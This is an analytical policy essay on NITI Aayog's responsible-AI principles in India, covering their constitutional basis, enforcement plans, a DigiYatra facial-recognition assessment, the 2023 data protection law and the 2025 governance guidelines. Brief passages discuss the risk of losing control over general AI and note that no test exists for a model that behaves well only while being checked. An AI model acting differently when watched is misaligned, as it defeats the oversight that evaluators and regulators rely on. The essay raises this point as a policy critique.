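NITI Aayog based its principles on "constitutional morality", the idea that the values of the Constitution take priority over prevailing social opinion. The Constitution protects minorities, so under this doctrine a majority's disapproval does not justify denying anyone a basic right. Part 1 cites two cases about gay sex, *Naz Foundation* and *Navtej Johar*, and attributes both to the Supreme Court. But *Naz Foundation* was a 2009 Delhi High Court judgment, which the Supreme Court overturned in 2013 before reaching the same result itself in *Navtej Johar* in 2018. The doctrine was thus well established by 2021, but Indian judges had recently disagreed about what it required.

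Part 1 lists the relevant rights and then the principles, without saying exactly which right supports which principle, so the matches in the table below are approximate. The last column gives the nearest of the five AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in May 2019. The list of OECD principles comes from CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras whose head contributed to Part 1.

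| Principle in Part 1 | Nearest constitutional basis | Nearest OECD principle |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Right to life (Article 21) | Robustness, security and safety |
| Equality | Equality before the law (Article 14) | Human-centred values and fairness |
| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | Bans on discrimination (Articles 15 and 16) | Human-centred values and fairness |
| Privacy and security | Right to privacy (Article 21) | Robustness, security and safety |
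| Transparency | Supreme Court rulings on transparent decisions | Transparency and explainability |
| Accountability | Accountability of the state for its actions | Accountability |
| Protection and reinforcement of positive human values | None that is clear | Human-centred values and fairness |

NITI Aayog could evidently have produced this list without the Constitution. It also wanted the principles to be compatible with international standards, and in June 2019 ministers from the G20, which includes India, had agreed to principles derived from the OECD's. Deriving the principles from the Constitution is useful only if the result requires something that the OECD's list does not.

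Article 15 of India's constitution bans discrimination by caste but also allows the government to make special provision for disadvantaged castes and tribes. Software that ignored caste could fail to deliver places or benefits that Indian law reserves for these groups, so a developer in India can't assume that a system is fair just because it ignores caste.

Elsewhere, basing the principles on the Constitution imposes few constraints. Fundamental rights mainly bind the state, so a private recruiter or lender has fewer constitutional duties. Article 38, which Part 1 cites on economic equality, is a directive to the government that courts cannot enforce. NITI Aayog's appeal to companies was largely commercial. It cited a survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which AI systems that customers saw as ethical scored 44 points higher on a measure of how readily customers recommend a product. This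 gives companies a reason to appear ethical, which does not always require being ethical.

The seventh principle may even contradict the doctrine of constitutional morality. The principle calls for AI that encourages good values and never upsets the harmony between communities. Accurate advice from a chatbot on marrying outside one's caste could disturb that harmony, yet constitutional morality exists to protect people who make such choices. Part 1 has no rule for resolving such a conflict, and it does not name any use of AI that the Constitution would forbid.

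### General AI and superintelligence

All seven principles come from the study of narrow AI. In the 2018 strategy, NITI Aayog defined narrow AI as limited to one task or a set number of tasks, and general AI as able to complete a wide range of tasks in a wide range of environments. It reported that most experts thought general AI was "a long way off". It also distinguished "weak" AI, which only appears to think, from "strong" AI, which has a conscious mind. It said that superintelligence usually meant general, strong AI that had surpassed human intelligence.

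This definition is unhelpful for judging risk because it includes consciousness. A system that was better than people at science, persuasion and hacking could do great damage whether or not it was conscious.

NITI Aayog nevertheless wanted India to work on general AI. It listed the subject among the possible research areas for COREs and put it first among the suggested topics for its "CERN for AI". It said that OpenAI had made a start with its mission to find a path to safe artificial general intelligence, and it called for a similar commitment on an international scale. But neither list includes research on keeping general AI under human control. The liability scheme would not have made up for this omission, since it would apply only after actual harm, and no developer could pay for a catastrophe.

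Part 1 dropped the subject, stating that it does not consider the broader ethical implications of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The 2020 slides had set the same limit, and neither gives a reason. One defence is that ministries needed advice about the systems they were buying, and Daly and her co-authors also restricted their survey to narrow AI. However, according to Daly and colleagues, the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019 had already called for long-term policy on the risks of general AI and superintelligence.

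The language models of 2026 are closer to NITI Aayog's description of general AI than to its description of narrow AI. The Carnegie Endowment said in 2026 that the risks from the most advanced AI had shifted since India's AI summit that year, making the summit's safety work more urgent. Balaraman Ravindran, the IIT Madras professor who had contributed to Part 1, headed the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI.

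Some of Part 1 still applies to such models, including its advice to monitor systems throughout their use and allow outside audits. Its self-assessment guide works less well, because developers following it set goals and test for a particular use, and a general model has too many uses to list. The guide also has no test for a model that behaves well only while people are checking it.

Roy has made no known public statement on catastrophic risk from AI or on loss of human control over it. The limits her teams set for their papers are not evidence of her own opinion. In an interview on 3 June 2026, reported in the Tribune's *AI solutions should be harnessed to address challenges in farm, health, education*, she said that "AI is just a route" and should be linked to practical problems in farming, health and education. The interview was about women entrepreneurs, and the report does not mention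 safety. Her colleague V. K. Saraswat, a member of NITI Aayog, recalled Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race and appealed for caution at a 2023 conference, according to Business Standard's *Humans need to safegaurd themselves from AI's risk*.

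## Enforcement, facial recognition and India's later AI rules

NITI Aayog began planning how to enforce its principles before it had finished writing them. Its *Working Document*, a set of slides on enforcement, was open for comments until 15 January 2021, a month before Part 1 came out. Comments again went to Roy's official email address. Deccan Herald had reported the deadline as 15 December, so NITI Aayog probably extended it, as it had for the earlier slides.

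The slides start from the premise that AI's risks depend on how it is used. Facial recognition that unlocks a phone affects little beyond the phone, while the same technique on street cameras allows mass surveillance. The main concern is safety in self-driving cars, discrimination in lending and wrongful exclusion in health care fraud checks. NITI Aayog concluded that no single set of rules could fit every case and that the rules should be stricter where the risk was greater.

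To guide this, it proposed an advisory body, the Council for Ethics and Technology, with seven tasks:

- keep the principles up to date;
- carry out research on the technical, legal and social issues;
- define responsible behaviour through standards and guidelines;
- give developers access to data and tools;
- educate officials, companies and the public;
- coordinate the regulators of different sectors;
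- represent India and other emerging economies in international talks.

Its members would include AI experts, lawyers, sector specialists, social scientists, civil society groups, companies and standards bodies. They would have no enforcement powers, because NITI Aayog thought existing regulators were best placed to handle enforcement. This makes sense for a bank's lending software, since banks already answer to a regulator, but less so for police cameras or software that screens job applicants, which have no comparable regulator.

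The slides proposed firmer oversight of AI that public bodies buy. An ethics committee would assess each system's likely harm, recommend whether to approve it, and be accountable for its compliance with the principles throughout its use. The committee would include a representative of the people the system served and would have to ensure whistleblowers were protected. Private companies would mostly regulate themselves, though compliance could be compulsory for "high risk" uses. NITI Aayog had not worked out how to identify these uses and asked the public for suggestions.

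### Part 2 and the missing council

The final version, *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021), appeared in August 2021 as Part 2. It kept the risk-based approach and borrowed its main rule almost word for word from Germany's Data Ethics Commission: the greater the potential for harm, the stricter the requirements. Low-risk systems would be left to self-regulation. Where the risk was unclear, regulators would watch small, controlled trials. The government should consider making responsible practices compulsory for systems that could violate fundamental rights or were highly likely to cause harm.

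Satish and Syal gave most of the work to the government. They wanted it to fund research, release more detailed public data with privacy protections, train officials, and write model contracts that settled who was liable if someone used AI in violation of the principles. It would also consider requiring a statement of likely social impact from every AI project it funded. They asked companies to put a senior manager in charge of responsible AI and to use outside audits and internal ethics boards. They wanted universities to teach ethics in AI courses and to extend their existing ethics review, which was mostly for medical research, to AI.

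Public procurement was the most practical place to start, since a ministry needs no new law to refuse to buy a system. But Part 2 is weaker on procurement than the slides. It replaces the accountable ethics committee with an expert committee that a project "may" set up, depending on the use, and drops the protection for whistleblowers. It keeps the council, adds experts on the environment, national security and cybersecurity, and gives it a remit covering all digital technology. Satish and Syal worried that the council could become "another layer of unnecessary supervision".

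The government never set up the council. MeitY had won control of the AI programme by September 2020, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. NITI Aayog was therefore designing a body to oversee a programme that another part of the government ran.

The Observer Research Foundation liked the mix of self-regulation and law but found serious gaps. Part 2 had no scale for rating risks, no criteria for choosing the council's members and no plan for checking AI already in use. MeitY would have to assign the responsibilities that NITI Aayog had left unassigned. One of the foundation's examples was facial recognition for taking attendance at schools in Delhi and Tamil Nadu. Under Part 2 the council would have helped decide whether this use was high-risk, so without a council it was unclear who would decide. NITI Aayog is not known to have replied.

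### Two uses of facial recognition and two kinds of error

NITI Aayog next applied the principles to a real system in its facial recognition paper, *Responsible AI for All*, released as a draft in November 2022. Roy signed the acknowledgments, which credit four researchers from the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a think tank in Delhi, and two NITI Aayog staff.

A facial recognition system finds a face in an image, converts its features into numbers, and compares these with stored faces. One-to-one verification checks a claimed identity against one stored face, as when someone unlocks a phone. One-to-many identification searches a collection of faces for a match, as when police look for a suspect in a crowd.

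Both can wrongly match two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two images of the same person (a false negative). Operators can reduce false positives by requiring a closer match, but that produces more false negatives.

False positives are a much bigger problem in one-to-many systems because these systems compare each face with many others. Suppose a system wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. If a station's cameras check 50,000 passers-by a day against a police list of 1,000 people, the system makes 50 million comparisons and produces about 500 false matches a day. If the same system verifies 50,000 honest travellers against their own photographs, it makes only 50,000 comparisons, and when it errs, it typically rejects someone who should pass.

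NITI Aayog recognised this difference and described the risks of police use at some length, with the example of a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false match. It also reported that Indian police forces had refused to give details of their systems, citing trade secrets. This secrecy makes it hard to prove that a match was wrong.

Accuracy also differs between groups. An audit of four commercial systems on Indian faces found average error rates of 0.5% for men and 3% for women. NITI Aayog also cited a better-known American result, in which error rates were 0.8% for light-skinned men and 34% for dark-skinned women. But that system was guessing people's sex rather than recognising them, so the Indian audit is the more useful warning for India.

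Storing and sharing face images creates other risks, whether or not the matches are accurate. Hackers can steal the images, and about 184,000 images of travellers leaked from a US border agency's trial. An agency can also reuse photographs that people gave for another purpose. In NITI Aayog's example, a person enrols in a national identity scheme, and their photograph goes to a second agency without their knowledge. A false match there could lead to monitoring or arrest, though the person never joined the second scheme.

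### DigiYatra as the test case

DigiYatra is a voluntary scheme that lets passengers pass through airport checkpoints using facial recognition. Passengers enrol through an app that stores their identity credential on their phone, and they share the credential with the airport before a flight. Cameras then check their faces at each checkpoint. The airport is supposed to delete the facial data 24 hours after departure. Passengers who don't enrol can still show their documents to security staff.

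Roy explained the choice in a statement published in Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Leveraging Responsible Tech*. After the principles came out, she said, "it was felt that the same must be enforced in a test case". She said NITI Aayog had commissioned the study, as a blueprint for putting the principles into practice, because it found Vidhi's independent research on the risks of unregulated facial recognition insightful. That earlier research included work on the Delhi Police and the danger of religious discrimination.

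Roy chose researchers who knew the hardest uses of facial recognition, but gave them one of the easier ones to examine, DigiYatra, which has willing users, decent photographs and a manual alternative. Such a scheme could meet the principles without showing that they would restrain the police.

NITI Aayog was also assessing a project it had helped to build. In 2021 the Digi Yatra Foundation, the non-profit company that runs the scheme, asked NITI Aayog to find a start-up to develop the system. It formed an expert committee and ran a competition with the foundation, Amazon Web Services and the government's Atal Innovation Mission. This work gave NITI Aayog useful inside knowledge, but an outside auditor would have been more credible.

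The table gives the safeguards that NITI Aayog found in DigiYatra's policy and its main recommendations under each principle.

| Principle | Existing safeguard | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | International standard for face images | Name an agency to publish standards on bias, errors and explanations |
| Equality | Special handling for elderly and disabled passengers | Get consent from each adult, not from the head of the family |
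| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | Manual checks for those who opt out | Keep manual checks permanently |
| Privacy and security | Credentials stay on the phone; deletion after 24 hours | Set time limits for each type of data and define any security exceptions |
| Transparency | Audits by "independent teams" | Specify who the teams are and allow non-government audits |
| Accountability | Complaints channel for airlines and travel agents | Add a full complaints procedure with appeals |
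| Positive human values | None listed | Let passengers withdraw consent and write rules for sharing data with agencies |

The most important findings were about privacy. DigiYatra's policy allowed the operator to change the deletion settings for security reasons and to share passenger data with any government agency. These clauses could override the promise to delete the data after 24 hours. NITI Aayog replied that sharing had to satisfy *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 judgment in which the Supreme Court recognised a right to privacy. Under that judgment, the state may restrict privacy only if the restriction has a legal basis and is proportionate to a legitimate aim. NITI Aayog left the details to a proposed ethics committee.

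### Recommendations beyond the airport

For facial recognition in general, NITI Aayog held that use should be voluntary and that greater efficiency was not enough reason to adopt it. It wanted a data protection law that bound state agencies, including the police, and strongly protected biometric data.

Developers would build systems that show which parts of a face produced a match and return no result when confidence is too low. A person would review doubtful cases. Public bodies would have to explain why they needed AI before buying it, and publish error rates for different groups. People could take complaints to an ombudsman.

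Publishing error rates by group is probably the most useful of these recommendations, because outsiders could see whether a system worked worse for women or for people from a particular region. But NITI Aayog's demand for openness has a large exception. Agencies could keep urgent surveillance secret to deal with a security threat or a "law-and-order situation", a term police could apply to many protests.

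### Objections and the 2024 revision

According to MediaNama, an Indian technology policy site, the Internet Freedom Foundation objected that NITI Aayog had failed to address the threat from police use and that DigiYatra had flaws in policy and practice. The first objection is slightly overstated, since the paper describes the dangers of police use and calls for a law to cover it. But the paper's detailed assessment concerns an airport, and the security exception weakens its general advice. SFLC.in welcomed the attempt to give guidance, and DSCI (2025), an industry body for data protection, was broadly supportive but asked for further safeguards.

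The consultation came too late to shape DigiYatra's launch. Comments closed on 30 November 2022, and the government launched the scheme at Delhi, Bengaluru and Varanasi airports the next day.

NITI Aayog published a revised version, dated April 2024, with a new disclaimer that made Vidhi alone responsible for the findings and opinions. The trade press still attributed them to NITI Aayog, as in Biometric Update's headline *Digi Yatra needs more individual control over data privacy, NITI Aayog argues*.

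The revision weakens several of the draft's recommendations. The draft said that an agency "must" be responsible for publishing standards, while the revision says "may". The revision replaces the draft's call for a data protection law binding the police with one sentence saying that MeitY was involved in establishing the framework. It also drops a reference to capturing faces "through covert means". However, it calls for clear rules on liability for harm and extends most of the advice to private companies.

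The revision is poor evidence of whether DigiYatra had adopted the recommendations, because it repeats nearly all of them without reporting what the foundation had done about each. It also says that nobody had yet assessed the improvements in service in depth. This could mean that little had changed, but parts of the text were out of date. The revision still refers to a "prospective" data protection law, although Parliament had passed one in August 2023. The only recommendation that clearly matches DigiYatra's policy is that passengers must opt in before companies can use their data for extra services, and the policy already included that rule in 2022.

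### The data protection law and MeitY's advisories

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gave India the general privacy law that NITI Aayog had wanted since 2018. Companies need consent or another permitted ground to use personal data, and a new Data Protection Board can fine them up to INR 250 crore.

On facial recognition, though, the Act falls well short of the 2022 draft. It has no special category for biometric data. The central government can exempt any state agency on grounds such as security or public order, and most of the duties don't apply to criminal investigations. A DigiYatra passenger therefore gains rights against the foundation but few against a police force that obtains the same data. Fines go to the government, and the Act doesn't provide compensation for people whose data a company has mishandled.

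The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months to comply with the main duties. On that timetable, most of the protections take effect in May 2027, almost nine years after the strategy recommended them.

MeitY moved faster on generative AI. In an advisory of 1 March 2024, it told platforms to get government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. After protests from start-ups and investors, MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March with a version that dropped the permission requirement but kept the advice to label unreliable output. Requiring permission could have given the government an early look at dangerous models, but the first advisory had no test for deciding which models were unreliable.

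MeitY introduced binding rules in February 2026 by amending its rules for online platforms. Platforms must now label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order. These rules address deception by people who use AI but do not require developers to test what their models can do.

### The 2025 guidelines

In January 2025 the government announced an AI Safety Institute, a network of universities and other research bodies under the IndiaAI Mission. MeitY's AI Governance Guidelines followed in November 2025. Balaraman Ravindran, who had also contributed to Parts 1 and 2, led the committee that drafted them. The guidelines are voluntary and advise against a separate AI law for now.

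The guidelines have seven "sutras", or guiding principles. They credit these to a Reserve Bank of India committee on AI in finance, not to NITI Aayog, though several are close to the principles in Part 1.

| Sutra | Nearest principle in Part 1 |
|---|---|
| Trust is the foundation | None |
| People first | Positive human values |
| Innovation over restraint | None |
| Fairness and equity | Equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination |
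| Accountability | Accountability |
| Understandable by design | Transparency |
| Safety, resilience and sustainability | Safety and reliability |

Privacy is no longer a separate principle, perhaps because India now has a privacy law. The more important change is "innovation over restraint", which gives responsible innovation priority over caution when other things are equal. Part 2 was also meant to encourage innovation, but to balance it against the risk of harm. A preference for going ahead is hard to defend when an AI system's failure could be irreversible.

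The guidelines go further than Part 1 in one respect. They list loss of control over AI systems among the risks and recommend human oversight, whereas Part 1 excluded general AI altogether. But they do not define a capability level at which a developer would have to stop or bring in outside testers.

They also revive much of the plan for the Council for Ethics and Technology. An AI Governance Group would coordinate ministries and regulators, a committee of experts would advise it, and the AI Safety Institute would do research and testing. Unlike NITI Aayog's council, these bodies have the backing of the ministry in charge of AI.

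NITI Aayog's own work on AI has moved towards the economy. It comes largely from the Frontier Tech Hub, led by Debjani Ghosh, a former president of NASSCOM. The hub's 2025 reports covered growth, jobs and informal workers. In June 2025, a disclosure manual from NITI Aayog (2025) still listed the 2018 strategy and all three papers on responsible AI.
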